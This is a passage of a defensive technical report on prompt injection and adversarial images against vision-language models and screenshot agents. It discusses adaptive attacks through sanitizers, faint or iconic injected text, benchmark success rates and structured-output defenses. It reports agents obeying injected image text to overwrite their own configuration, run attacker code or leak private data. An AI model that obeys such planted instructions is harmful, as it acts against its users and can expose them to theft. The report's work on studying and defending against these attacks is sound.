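The first accuracy figures reported for a purifier can be much too high, as happened with MimicDiffusion. Its developers reported 92.7% accuracy under attack. Kassis and colleagues found that the test program computed the gradient incorrectly, because the calculation needs second derivatives, which standard software turns off by default. After they corrected this, accuracy fell to 25.8% with a majority vote over the purified copies and to 2.7% when every copy had to be classified correctly.

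### Steering a vision-language model's answers

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (*Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, 2025) hid signals in pictures to change the slant of a model's answers. For example, a user might ask about a chart of a falling stock and get a relevant answer that presents the fall as a chance to buy. This is harder to notice than a wrong caption because the model still describes the picture correctly.

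Three defenses were tested on MiniGPT-4, an open model from 2023. The attacks were meant to make its answers positive or negative in tone. With unaltered images, 18% of the answers were positive and 16% negative, so only rates above these are evidence of an attack. Each table cell gives the success rate for positive answers, then for negative ones.

| Defense | Faint signal over the whole image | Signal in a visible patch |
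|---|---|---|
| None | 44% / 33% | 54% / 33% |
| JPEG compression | 23% / 10% | 52% / 26% |
| Gaussian noise | 66% / 32% | 55% / 32% |
| DiffPure | 23% / 11% | 25% / 18% |

The faint signal changed pixel values by up to 32 levels. JPEG compression reduced its success rates to roughly those of unaltered images but barely affected the visible patch, which Zhang and colleagues offer as an example of how an attacker could adapt. A user may notice the patch, and the researchers leave the design of a hidden adaptive attack to future work.

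DiffPure stopped both versions almost completely. This is only weak evidence that it would stop an informed attacker, because it's unclear whether the patch was computed through the purifier. The classifier results above suggest that computing it that way could make a large difference.

The table's row for Gaussian noise contradicts the paper's text, which describes noise as about as effective as JPEG compression. In the table, noise did nothing against negative answers and raised the rate of positive ones from 44% to 66%. Either the table or the text must be wrong, so the experiment can't support the use of noise.

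### Image attacks on computer-using agents

In *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, Seip and Hein (2026) directly measured what an attacker gains by anticipating compression. Their agents chose one of five products in an online shop from a screenshot. The attacker could change one product's picture by about 8 levels per pixel value, but could not control the other products or where that product appeared.

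The attacker didn't know where the agent would have to click, so he couldn't aim for a particular answer. Instead, he increased the model's attention to his picture, meaning the weights that determine how much each part of the input affects the next token. For the adaptive version of the attack, Seip and Hein computed the perturbation through a smooth approximation of JPEG compression, then tested it with real compression at quality 75. The table shows how often each model chose the attacker's product.

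| Model | Unaltered picture | Attack, no compression | Attack, JPEG | Attack that anticipates JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 19.5% | 93.3% | 21.6% | 53.3% |
| GLM-4.6V | 21.9% | 82.5% | 22.2% | 32.4% |
| Kimi-VL | 20.2% | 97.7% | 19.2% | 34.4% |
| EvoCUA | 21.6% | 75.4% | 27.5% | 45.1% |

JPEG compression lowered the ordinary attack's average from 87% to 23%, close to the 20% expected by chance. An attacker who anticipated the compression raised the average to 41%, recovering a little under a third of the loss. The sanitizer was still useful, but much less than it appeared when tested only against the ordinary attack. This was also a first attempt at anticipating the compression, and a better one might recover more.

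Han and colleagues' shopping attack, which allowed changes of up to 16 levels, still succeeded 75% of the time at the same quality setting, even though it apparently wasn't designed to survive compression. The same sanitizer can therefore look almost perfect or almost useless, depending on which existing attack the tester picks.

Noise with a standard deviation of 8 levels also brought Seip and Hein's ordinary attack down to between 19% and 28%. They note that an attacker can account for JPEG compression, blur and brightness changes when computing the attack, because these give the same result every time. They exclude noise from this list. However, EOT is designed to handle such random steps, so the noise results also need an adaptive test.

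Attackers can plan for resizing in the same way. In *MIP against Agent* (2025), the attacker controls only a patch of the agent's screenshot, such as a picture in a social media post. The researchers computed the patch using a smooth approximation of the agent's resizing step, so that it would still work after resizing.

Many defense tests still don't include attackers who know the sanitizer. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) used instructions written into images to test JPEG compression and a method that halves an image's resolution and then enlarges it again. The researchers state that they did not adapt their attacks to these defenses. Such a test can show that a sanitizer fails, but not that it would withstand an attacker who knows how it works.

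### Limits on real attackers

The attackers in these experiments often have advantages that a real one would lack, such as computing power. To attack purification on CIFAR-10, Kassis and colleagues averaged over up to 128 purified copies at every step, and larger pictures require far more computation. Athalye and colleagues don't count slowing an attack as a defense, since making it take ten seconds instead of one doesn't make the model more robust. Nasr and colleagues similarly argue that a defense isn't secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day. That standard makes sense for an agent with access to passwords, especially as one finished image can reach thousands of agents. But the cost of computing might deter a seller who wants a few more sales.

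Attackers may also have to make smaller changes than researchers do, but only if a person looks at the picture. When Zhang and colleagues lowered their limit on these changes from 32 levels to 16, the share of positive answers fell from 44% to 26%.

Another advantage is access to the model's internal parameters, which most of these attacks need and which companies don't publish for commercial models. Attackers can compute an image on an open model and hope that it also works on a commercial one, but it often doesn't. GPT-4o's answers were positive 23% of the time with Zhang and colleagues' images, compared with 28% with unaltered images. Seip and Hein computed images for three open models at once and tried them on two small commercial ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose the attacker's product 25% of the time instead of 21%, and GPT-5.4 nano chose it 18% of the time instead of 21%.

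However, defenders can't safely assume that attacks will transfer poorly. Ding and colleagues' attack, described in the section on pixel transformations, worked on GPT and Gemini models in 53% to 82% of trials by a loose measure of success. Some companies build their agents by fine-tuning open models, and Seip and Hein found that their attack also worked on fine-tuned versions they had not used to compute it.

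An attacker who lacks the model's parameters can still improve an image by watching how the system responds. Gao and colleagues' attack on a commercial image service, for example, used up to 3,000 queries per image. An operator can limit queries and block accounts that send many similar images. These measures work less well if the sanitizer is public, because the attacker can test images on his own copy of it, using his own account with the model's provider.

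Keeping the sanitizer secret also helps, but Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that it doesn't help enough. One of the defenses they broke, MELON, runs the model a second time with a different, hidden request and raises an alarm if the model still tries to take the same actions. An attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of this method and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it. Secret random numbers are weaker protection than a secret method, because an attacker using EOT needs to know only the range of possible numbers. If the sanitizer draws new numbers for every submission, the attacker can also resubmit the same image until he gets a favorable draw.

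### Certified defenses

A certified defense comes with a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the model's answer, and the proof doesn't depend on which attacks a tester tried. The most common kind, randomized smoothing, makes many copies of the image, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most frequent answer.

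Suppose the model gives that answer on a share p of all possible noisy copies. The limit on watermark detectors in the section on pixel transformations applies here too. After a change of total size Δ, the model must still give the same answer on at least this share of copies:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Δ/σ)

As before, Δ is the square root of the summed squared changes. The answer keeps its majority as long as this share is above one half, which is certain if Δ is smaller than the certified radius

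R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

For example, if σ is 25 brightness levels and the model gives the same answer on 99% of noisy copies, R = 25 × 2.33 ≈ 58 levels. R limits the total change across all the color values in the image. A picture of 768 by 512 pixels has about 1.18 million of these values, and changing each by 16 levels gives Δ = 16 × √1,180,000 ≈ 17,400, about 300 times the certified radius. The certificate covers a 16-level change to only 13 values, or about four pixels.

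Adjusting the settings doesn't close this gap. If the model gave the same answer on 99.999% of noisy copies, the radius would still be only about 107. At 99% agreement, covering the whole perturbation would take noise with a standard deviation of almost 7,500 levels on a 256-level scale. Shrinking the image to 224 by 224 pixels reduces Δ to about 6,200, still more than 100 times the original radius.

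The certificate also requires a lot of computation. The system can only estimate p from a sample, and it needs about 300 noisy copies that all give the same answer to establish with 95% confidence that p is at least 99%. An agent that takes 30 screenshots per task would need 9,000 model runs. Kassis and colleagues say they left certified versions of purification out of their tests for similar reasons, because the guarantees cover only small changes and require thousands of noisy copies per image.

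Smoothing is also harder to apply to free text, because it depends on finding the most common answer, and a model may word the same caption differently every time. The operator first has to reduce the output to a choice from a fixed set, such as the total on a receipt or whether an agent should send an email. The certificate then guarantees that a small perturbation can't change that choice. It doesn't cover the rest of the text, which could still contain a false statement or a malicious link.

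A certificate also guarantees only that the model makes the same choice for the altered picture as for the original. If the attacker made the whole picture, there is no harmless original. Certifying a picture of a legible instruction would merely confirm that the model reliably follows the instruction despite small changes to the picture.

The defenses that Zhang and colleagues, and Seip and Hein, tested on vision-language models have no certificate. An operator offered a certificate against instructions in images should ask which output it covers, how large the total change to the image may be, and how many model runs each image requires.

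### A test procedure

The requirement already states what the attacker knows, but the tester should also state what the attacker may change and what counts as success. Athalye and colleagues say that any convincing test should at least let the attacker know the model's architecture and training method and send queries to the model. Testing against attackers with different levels of knowledge shows how much of the protection depends on secrecy.

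| What the attacker has | How to run the test |
|---|---|
| No knowledge of the sanitizer | Send images computed for the model alone |
| The sanitizer's code and a similar open model | Compute images through both, then send them to the real system |
| Access to the running system | Improve images using its answers, within the number of queries a real attacker could make |
| The model, the sanitizer and all settings except the random numbers | Compute images through the whole system, using BPDA and EOT where needed |

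Customers of a commercial model can't run the last test on it, but they can run it on an open model instead. This shows how easily an attacker can get a signal through the sanitizer, but not how the commercial model would react.

Each attack has to pass through everything the real system does to an image: decoding, resizing, sanitizing, any further resizing by the provider, and processing by the agent's own software. Seip and Hein saved their finished images as ordinary files before measuring success, because rounding to whole pixel values can weaken a perturbation. Results also depend on the exact image size. Zhao and colleagues hid words in textures, and when the images were shrunk to 128 pixels per side, the words appeared in 31% of trials with Claude but only 7% with Gemini. At 224 pixels, they appeared in at most 11% of trials with any model.

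The tester should combine several kinds of attack and count an image as a failure of the sanitizer if any of them succeeds. If three attacks each work on a different 10% of the images, the sanitizer fails on 30% of them. The tester should also have people try to beat the sanitizer. Nasr and colleagues held a contest with more than 500 participants, who together succeeded on every case in a selected set, while the automated search succeeded on 69% of them.

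The test sizes given with the requirement, such as 3,000 attempts without a success for a limit of 1 in 1,000, are based on the chance of seeing no successes in n independent attempts. If the true success rate is r, that chance is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. The upper limit on the success rate, with 95% confidence, is therefore about 3/n if no attempt succeeds and about 4.7/n if one does.

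The attempts must be independent. Seip and Hein tested 40 altered product pictures in 25 shop layouts each, for 1,000 trials per model and set of instructions. If none had succeeded, reporting a limit of 0.3% would be misleading, because there were only 40 different attack images. The limit on the share of such images that work would be 3/40, or 7.5%. Similarly, sending one image through a randomized sanitizer many times measures how reliably that image works. How far the result applies to new images depends on how many different images were tested.

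Athalye and colleagues list several checks for whether a failed attack points to a faulty attack rather than a strong sanitizer. Many small steps should work better than a single large one, and an attacker with full access should do better than one who sees only the answers. Random guessing should not find successful images that the gradient method misses. Success should also rise as the attacker is allowed larger changes, and reach 100% when there is no limit. In a test with captions, an attacker with no limit could replace the photograph with another that fits the caption he wants, so a method that still fails must have a fault.

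The scoring also needs checking. Without Zhang and colleagues' figures for unaltered images, the 23% of answers that were positive after JPEG compression might look like successful attacks. Nasr and colleagues warn that models used as judges make mistakes and can be fooled, and they checked their successful attacks by hand.

If the operator changes the sanitizer to stop the attacks that got through, the old results no longer apply. The testers have to design new attacks against the changed version, because an attacker would do the same.

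## Dealing with instructions that are legible in the picture

Suppose an invoice uses dark gray type 12 pixels high, and its footer contains an instruction in the same type for the model to approve the payment. Any pixel processing that leaves the invoice total readable also leaves the instruction readable, because the two differ only in meaning. The attacker only needs to make the instruction as clear as the text around it, without knowing the model's internal parameters or the sanitizer's settings.

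*Repeat-After-Me*, by researchers at UC Berkeley and Meta, measured how well legible instructions work on models from the first half of 2026. The researchers wrote one line across the top of each of 100 scanned documents and sent each document to a model with an ordinary question about its contents. An attack counted as successful only if the model sent other software the exact command the attacker had specified. The wording exploited models' willingness to follow requests about how an answer should begin. Another AI model rewrote the line until it worked, using up to 1,600 queries per document. The attack succeeded on 47% of the documents with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and on 85% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the same tests, a method by Ding and colleagues that uses faint pixel changes never succeeded on more than 10%.

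Saving the images as low-quality JPEGs lowered the success rates to 21% for GPT-5.5, 24% for Claude and 65% for Gemini. Halving the resolution and then enlarging the images again lowered the rates to 4%, 25% and 57%. Both treatments also degrade the document's own text, and the paper doesn't report whether the models could still answer the users' questions. An attacker who expected such a treatment could use larger letters.

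Pixel processing helps mainly against text that is fainter, smaller or more distorted than the text the user needs. Attackers who want to hide an instruction from people have to write it that way, which usually lowers their success rate.

### Faint and small text

Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, measured this trade between visibility and success. They chose a fairly uniform region of a photograph, such as pavement, and computed its average color. They then added a fixed offset to the red, green and blue values and wrote the instruction in the resulting color. At an offset of +20, the letters are 20 of 255 levels brighter than the region's average.

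| Offset | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| +20 | 64% |
| +15 | 52% |
| 0 | 18% |

Some attacks succeeded even at an offset of 0 because real pavement varies from pixel to pixel, so letters in a single flat color remain faintly visible against it. When the researchers matched the color more closely to the background, the success rate fell further. It was at most 25% when each letter took the average color of the patch behind it, and at most 10% when they shifted the brightness of each pixel separately. Bright purple letters succeeded 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the wording.

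The model was GPT-4-turbo, which newer models have long since replaced. The photographs came from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. The researchers submitted each image five times but don't state how many images the table covers. The attack only had to make the model output a meaningless string, and the model received no question from a user with the image, so the instruction had no competing task to override. That makes 64% a poor guide to attacks on a working agent. Nagaraja and colleagues call the text nearly invisible but report no test with viewers, and many people would notice a difference of 20 levels on a plain surface.

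*Repeat-After-Me* also tested its attack with weaker contrast. The researchers placed the text on a dark band and lightened the band until it nearly matched the page.

| Brightness of the band | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| 128 | 30% | 26% | 82% |
| 178 | 13% | 0% | 82% |
| 238 (almost the color of the page) | 0% | 0% | 77% |

If the letters were white, they differed from the lightest band by only 17 levels. The example requirement for the receipt reader was that text must disappear at 10 levels or fewer and survive at 40 or more, so a sanitizer could meet it and still let this text through. The effect of type size also varied by model. With 8-pixel letters, the attack succeeded 5% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 7% on Claude, but 76% on Gemini. An operator who changes models should therefore measure these thresholds again.

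Faint text can do harm even when a specialist is looking at the picture. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tried to make models overlook cancer in 18 medical images, including scans, tissue samples and photographs of skin, each showing a confirmed malignant lesion. In 594 attacks, they put the instruction in the prompt, on the image or on the preceding image. The share of missed lesions rose by 33 percentage points for Claude 3 Opus, 40 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 51 for Reka Core and 67 for GPT-4o. Low-contrast or tiny text was about as harmful as large, clear text with GPT-4o and Reka Core, but low contrast weakened the attack on the Claude models.

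Those models all date from 2024, but later ones have the same weakness. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) added misleading text to 100 video clips of operations and other procedures. When the text stayed on screen for the whole clip, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 80% to 50%, and that of OpenAI's o4-mini-high from 65% to 24%. The researchers also tried an overlay that imitated information from a medical device, which an attacker wouldn't have to make faint because such text belongs on the screen. On ten clips that showed bleeding, this overlay lowered o4-mini-high's accuracy from 80% to 50% and Gemini's from 100% to 93%.

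### Photographed and distorted text

Text on a sign or a printed shirt usually reaches the model tilted, blurred or unevenly lit. Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues at Cisco, which sells security products, tested how these distortions affect four models. They turned 1,000 harmful requests into pictures of text and counted how often a model gave any useful help. The tests indicate when a model can read distorted text, but they don't measure prompt injection, because the harmful requests come from the user.

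At a font size of 6 pixels, between 0.3% and 24% of the requests succeeded, depending on the model. Success rates rose quickly as the font size increased to 10 pixels, then leveled off. Tilting the text by 30 degrees roughly halved the success rate on three of the models. Heavy blur lowered the rate from 16.4% to 0.7% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but moderate blur made almost no difference to Mistral Large 3, which still helped with 73.5% of the requests.

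In a second article, *Reading Between the Pixels*, Cisco altered damaged pictures so that models could read them again. It selected 50 requests that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had answered as typed text but not as damaged pictures. Changing the pixels by up to an eighth of the brightness range raised the share of requests Claude answered from 0% to 28% for heavily blurred text, and the share GPT-4o answered from 0% to 16% for text rotated by 90 degrees. Cisco computed the changes on four other models, without access to the two targets. With 6-pixel text, the changes let GPT-4o read many more of the requests, but it refused most of them and answered only one.

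According to Cisco, the changes did not make the text any clearer to people, so text that a reviewer can't read may still be legible to a model. But the team altered pictures that were already blurred and sent them directly to the models, so the experiment doesn't show that an attacker can undo a sanitizer's blur.

DeepKeep, another security vendor, tested instructions hidden in images in public code repositories. *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) reports that the company's InkJect attack worked on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5. The article describes white text on a white background, but the two whites must have differed slightly, or the image would have contained no text. It also says that skewing the text defeated scanners that read text in images, while the models could still read it. DeepKeep says success varied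 between models, but the article gives no rates.

### Instructions without words

*Securing Agentic AI*, published in 2025 by NVIDIA's security testers, describes instructions that contain no letters. A row of pictures showing a printer, a waving person and a globe led a model to write a program that prints "Hello, World". A cat next to a document stood for the Unix command `cat`, which displays a file, and a trash can next to a document led to a command that deletes a file.

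These work because developers train models to solve visual puzzles and to connect pictures with words. In the models NVIDIA discusses, the vector for a picture of a stop sign lies close to the one for the word "stop". Software that looks for text would find none in such a picture. Blurring wouldn't help much either, since a cat remains recognizable at a resolution far too low for reading text.

NVIDIA's article demonstrates the attack but gives no success rates, and it doesn't describe a user's task that the puzzle had to override. Puzzles are also poorly suited to precise instructions. Two icons are enough for "delete a file", but an account number or a web address would be hard to express without characters. The risk is greatest for an agent that already has a particular file open and can act on a vague command.

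### Finding text and masking it

Optical character recognition (OCR) software locates text in a picture and converts it to characters. A sanitizer can use it to find and paint over all the text. This suits the example photo classifier, which doesn't need to read. The receipt reader and the screenshot agent do need to read, so the sanitizer has to choose which text to cover for them. If a screenshot agent's own software controls the browser, it could mask text inside pictures on the page and leave buttons and ordinary page text alone. The agent would then lose product labels and the captions in diagrams, and it could still read an instruction in the page's text.

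OCR software and the model read text differently, and an attacker can exploit the difference. DeepKeep's skewed letters are one example. The defender can narrow the gap by having the protected model transcribe the picture, but then an instruction in the picture can also affect the transcription.

Syed, Abdel Moaty and Almutairi (2025), in *Toward Trustworthy Agentic AI*, propose a visual sanitizing agent that masks only suspicious areas. It reads text in the image with OCR, checks the metadata, and uses a neural network to look for unusual patches. It then gives each patch a trust score and blurs or covers the low-scoring ones. A similar agent cleans typed text, and a third checks the model's output before other software acts on it.

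The paper reports that the whole system detected 94% of attacks, compared with 52% for keyword filtering. Accuracy on harmless tasks was 96%, against 94% for a model without the system. The paper doesn't describe the test set, report results for images and text separately, or give a false alarm rate. Covering parts of a picture is unlikely to make a model more accurate, so the two-point gain may be due to chance. The detection rate also looks less impressive against a persistent attacker. If each of 15 different attempts has a 6% chance of escaping detection, the chance that at least one gets past is 1 − 0.94¹⁵ ≈ 60%.

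### Judging what the text means

An alternative to covering all text is to have a classifier try to decide which text is an attack. *Repeat-After-Me* tested several versions of this idea, using the smaller model GPT-5-mini to read each document. The table shows how often the attacks still succeeded.

| Added defense | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
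| Standing instruction to treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Transcript with suspected injections left out | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same transcript, with a warning about the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Complete transcript between two warnings | 21% | 6% | 5% |

The protected model received the original image in every case, so leaving an instruction out of the transcript didn't remove it from the input. Adding a warning to the filtered transcript helped Claude and Gemini considerably. On all three models, the complete transcript, with the attacker's words still in it, worked better than the filtered transcript without a warning. Sending only the filtered text would block the image channel, but the model would lose layout, drawings and anything the OCR missed.

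None of these attacks was designed to evade the defenses, so an attacker who knew about them would probably succeed more often. The paper also doesn't report how often GPT-5-mini removed legitimate text or whether the models still answered users' questions correctly. Those figures matter because many harmless documents contain instructions, such as "sign here" on a form or "press reset" in a manual.

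An attack may also contain no command. In the surgical study, one overlay stated that no bleeding had been detected. A classifier trained to find commands could miss that, and one that rejected every statement about bleeding would remove genuine readings from the screen. Clusmann and colleagues tried having a second model check the image for malicious content, but this didn't solve the problem for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. A prompt demanding ethical behavior lowered the attack's success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%, but did not help the other three models.

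Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest a check that needs less computation. A neural network converts the image and the text of known attacks into vectors, and a small distance between them suggests that a model will read the image as that text. Across font sizes and types of damage, the distance's correlation with attack success ranged from −0.71 to −0.99. But this correlation mostly reflects how readable the text is, and it doesn't measure how often the check would catch new attacks or flag harmless pages. In Cisco's second article, researchers deliberately reduced the same kind of distance to make attacks work.

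### Flattening faint text or bringing it out

On a plain page, flattening everything within 20 levels of the background's brightness would erase the text that differed from the background by 17 levels, which Gemini obeyed 77% of the time. On pavement whose texture stays within the same range, it would also erase letters with an offset of 0, because those are visible only against the texture. The flattening has to erase the difference completely, because weakening the contrast would have protected GPT-5.5 and Claude in the *Repeat-After-Me* tests but barely helped Gemini.

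The same threshold deletes useful faint marks, such as faded totals and the pale grid lines of a chart. To estimate this loss, the operator can sort harmless images by the contrast of their faintest useful text. If 3% of receipts have a total within 20 levels of the paper, the sanitizer will make about 3% of totals unreadable, which is 15 times the loss the example requirement allows.

The sanitizer can also amplify faint text so that a person or OCR software can find it. Multiplying every difference from the local background by 10 turns a difference of three levels into 30. It also turns paper grain of two levels into 20, so a detector will raise more false alarms on textured pages. The sanitizer should use the amplified copy only for inspection, since sending it to the model would make a faint instruction easier to read. It can send the model the flattened copy instead.

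### Showing the user the processed image

Trail of Bits recommended showing users exactly what the model receives, so that they can see text that appears only after the image is shrunk. This also helps with faint text if the display includes the amplified copy. It doesn't remove any text that the task needs, and a false alarm means only that the user stops to examine a harmless mark.

The detection rate depends on whether anyone looks at the pictures. An agent that takes 30 screenshots per task would show its user 30 pictures, nearly all of them harmless. If attacks in images were as rare as those Nakibly and Babo found in GitHub text, a reviewer would see millions of ordinary pictures for each malicious one. Showing every image therefore makes most sense when a person uploads one picture and waits for the answer. An agent could instead show the relevant picture only before a sensitive action,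 and the software would have to wait for the user's approval before carrying it out.

### How well current models resist

Models don't obey every instruction they can read. *Repeat-After-Me* tested images with the attacker's goal written in plain language, and the attack succeeded 9% of the time on GPT-5.5, 18% on Gemini and never on Claude. The paper's special wording, before any rewriting, succeeded on 6%, 32% and 4% of the documents respectively. Most of the success against GPT-5.5 and Claude therefore came from repeated attempts. For documents on which the attack eventually worked, the median search took 12 rounds with GPT-5.5 and 17 with Claude, at 32 versions per round.

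Adding an image can also make a text attack more effective. The researchers simulated OpenClaw, an AI agent that can use a computer's files and tools, in a public Discord chat. The agent's prompts included repeated warnings against instructions from outsiders. Text alone made the agent overwrite one of its own configuration files in 0% of tests with GPT-5.5 and 32% with Gemini. Adding an image raised those rates to 90% and 100%. One such attack also made a real OpenClaw agent using Gemini run the attacker's program.

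The researchers placed the image in the user's message in their tests, and they expect the attack to work less well if the image arrives as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority, so an operator whose software offers the choice should deliver outside images that way.

Anthropic's newer models did much better on a fixed set of attacks. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, includes benchmark results from the security company Gray Swan. The benchmark has 1,804 attacks from public competitions, chosen because they worked on several models. Its 37 scenarios cover coding, tool use and operating a computer through its graphical interface. The table gives the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds.

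| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. The Claude models ran without Anthropic's added safeguards against prompt injection. Other safety filters blocked some requests, which then went to an older Claude model, but this barely changed the results.

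Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable when operating a graphical interface, the part of the test closest to injection through screenshots. Attacks there succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0% in tool use. If the attempts were independent, the 4.1% rate would mean about 0.28% per attempt, or 28 times the 1-in-10,000 limit in the example requirement for the screenshot agent. This estimate is uncertain because only five attacks succeeded in the benchmark's 7,124 runs.

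Attack success rates can also rise when new attacks appear. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives earlier results from the same benchmark, in which attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 2.8% against Fable 5 after 15 attempts. By September, after Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report, those figures had risen to 4.8% and 6.5%. Other test conditions had also changed, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

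The Decoder reports that in a separate test of browser agents, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software in any of 129 scenarios. The true success rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as 2.3%, with 95% confidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, reports that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in at least some circumstances.

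### After repeated attempts

The news site VentureBeat reports February 2026 results for attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 while it operated a graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, 57.1% had succeeded by then. The 200-attempt figures match 11 and 8 out of 14, so the test may have included few scenarios.

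About a fifth of the attacks still failed after 200 attempts, although an attacker with an independent 17.8% chance on each attempt would almost certainly succeed within 30. Some scenarios were therefore probably much harder than others, and an average rate per attempt can overstate the danger in some tasks and understate it in others. The operator should separately test the tasks where a successful attack would do the most damage, and limit how often one sender can try.

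Limiting attempts helps less if the attacker can practice elsewhere. Text that *Repeat-After-Me* developed against Claude Opus 4.7 worked unchanged 20% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 39% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Text developed on one document also worked on a different document with a different question, in 30% of cases with GPT-5.5 and 56% with Gemini. An attacker can therefore make hundreds of attempts on his own account and send the victim only the version that worked.

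## Restricting what the image-reading model may pass on

An operator who can't remove an instruction from an image can still limit what happens after a model reads it. A separate model reads the image and fills in a form whose fields accept only certain values, such as a number within a range or one item from a list. Ordinary code rejects anything else before it reaches another model or program. The image-reading model may still follow an instruction in the image, but it can pass on only values that the form allows.

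The reader also has no tools, and it receives no private data that an attacker could make it reveal. *Repeat-After-Me* shows why withholding private data matters. The researchers put a fictional user's personal details in a model's standing instructions, asked it not to reveal them, and then gave it one of their altered documents. Claude Opus 4.7 revealed the detail the attacker wanted in 90% of cases, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 99%.

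### Counting the permitted answers

If a form allows N different answers, an image can pass at most log₂ N bits through the form. This limit holds for any model and any attack, even if the attacker knows the whole system. The table applies the limit to a receipt.

| Field | Permitted values | Number of values | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 0.00 to 9,999.99 | 1,000,000 | 19.9 |
| Date | Any day in one year | 365 | 8.5 |
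| Category | One of eight | 8 | 3.0 |
| Whole form | | 2.92 billion | 31.4 |

The 60-character instruction from the capacity calculation needs 480 bits, about 15 times the 31 bits this form can hold. The form also has no free-text field, so the attacker can't use those 31 bits to spell out a sentence.

By the small message criterion, even 31 bits could be too many, since a single bit can trigger an action that someone has prepared. But ordinary code determines what happens with each permitted answer, so the operator can check whether any answer would trigger such an action. If the code only records an expense, the worst result is a false expense record.

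Small oversights can remove the limit. A "notes" field would let free text through, and so would an error message that quotes the rejected answer. Numbers need a range, because an integer of unlimited length can encode any text. The 480-bit instruction would fit in a 145-digit number, which a language model might decode. The seller's name is harder to restrict. The image-reading model could choose from a list of 4,000 known suppliers, which adds 12 bits, and the user could type any name not on the list.

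Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply the same reasoning in a system called FIDES. FIDES labels data by origin and type, and ranks types by how much information they can carry, from yes-or-no answers at the bottom, through choices from a list, to free text at the top. A policy can bar free text from an untrusted source from affecting an important action but allow a yes-or-no answer from the same source, because that limits the source's influence to one bit.

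### Testing agents that use forms

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025), Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues tested forms on three agents that handle text from strangers. The forms let the model reading that text return only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from fixed lists. Each pair of figures gives the result for the ordinary agent first, then for the agent with the form.

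| Agent | Tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping, based on GPT-4o | 21.8% / 22.4% | 31.7% / 0% |
| Scheduling meetings, based on GPT-4o | 90.0% / 91.0% | 63.0% / 0% |
| Fixing software bugs, based on GPT-5.2 | 68.3% / 45.0% | 98.9% / 0% |

The researchers tested each agent with one prepared attack text, which would be weak evidence that an ordinary filter works. Here, the zeros don't depend on the choice of text, because the form keeps the attacker's words from reaching the model that acts.

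The shopping agent's reader reduced each customer review to two scores from 0 to 10, and the scheduling agent's reader turned emails into a list of time slots. Neither agent needed the original wording. The bug-fixing agent received a bug category and a list of suspicious places in the code. It didn't receive the user's explanation of what had gone wrong, which probably accounts for most of its loss.

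### Captions as a barrier

Some defenses replace the image with a caption, so the model that answers or acts never receives the image. But because a caption is free text, an image-reading model that follows an instruction in the image can copy that instruction into the caption word for word.

*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (2024) measured this on web agents. When attackers had full access to the captioning model, 92% of the captions contained their text, and 31% of the attacks succeeded. When the agent's own model wrote the captions and the attackers couldn't inspect it, 38% of the captions carried the attack, and 19% of the attacks succeeded. Newer models have replaced those agents, but a caption can still contain any sentence.

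The best-known caption defense, ECSO, is meant to stop users from obtaining harmful content, not to block hidden instructions. As *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (2024) describes it, the model first answers normally and then judges whether its answer is harmful. If so, it describes the image in words and answers again from the description alone. But an injected instruction may ask for something as ordinary as sending a file, which the model may not judge harmful.

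Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks*, tested ECSO on five models with harmful requests disguised as code or formal logic. With text alone, ECSO made almost no difference. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one type of attack succeeded 83% of the time with or without it. Attaching an unrelated picture lowered the rate to 10%, and a blank white one lowered it to 14%. The benefit therefore came from the presence of an image rather than anything in the caption, probably because the image triggered the second check. Adding the unrelated picture to every request also made the models refuse 20% to 79% of harmless ones. The researchers don't present the method as a robust defense, and their results provide little evidence about instructions hidden in the image itself.

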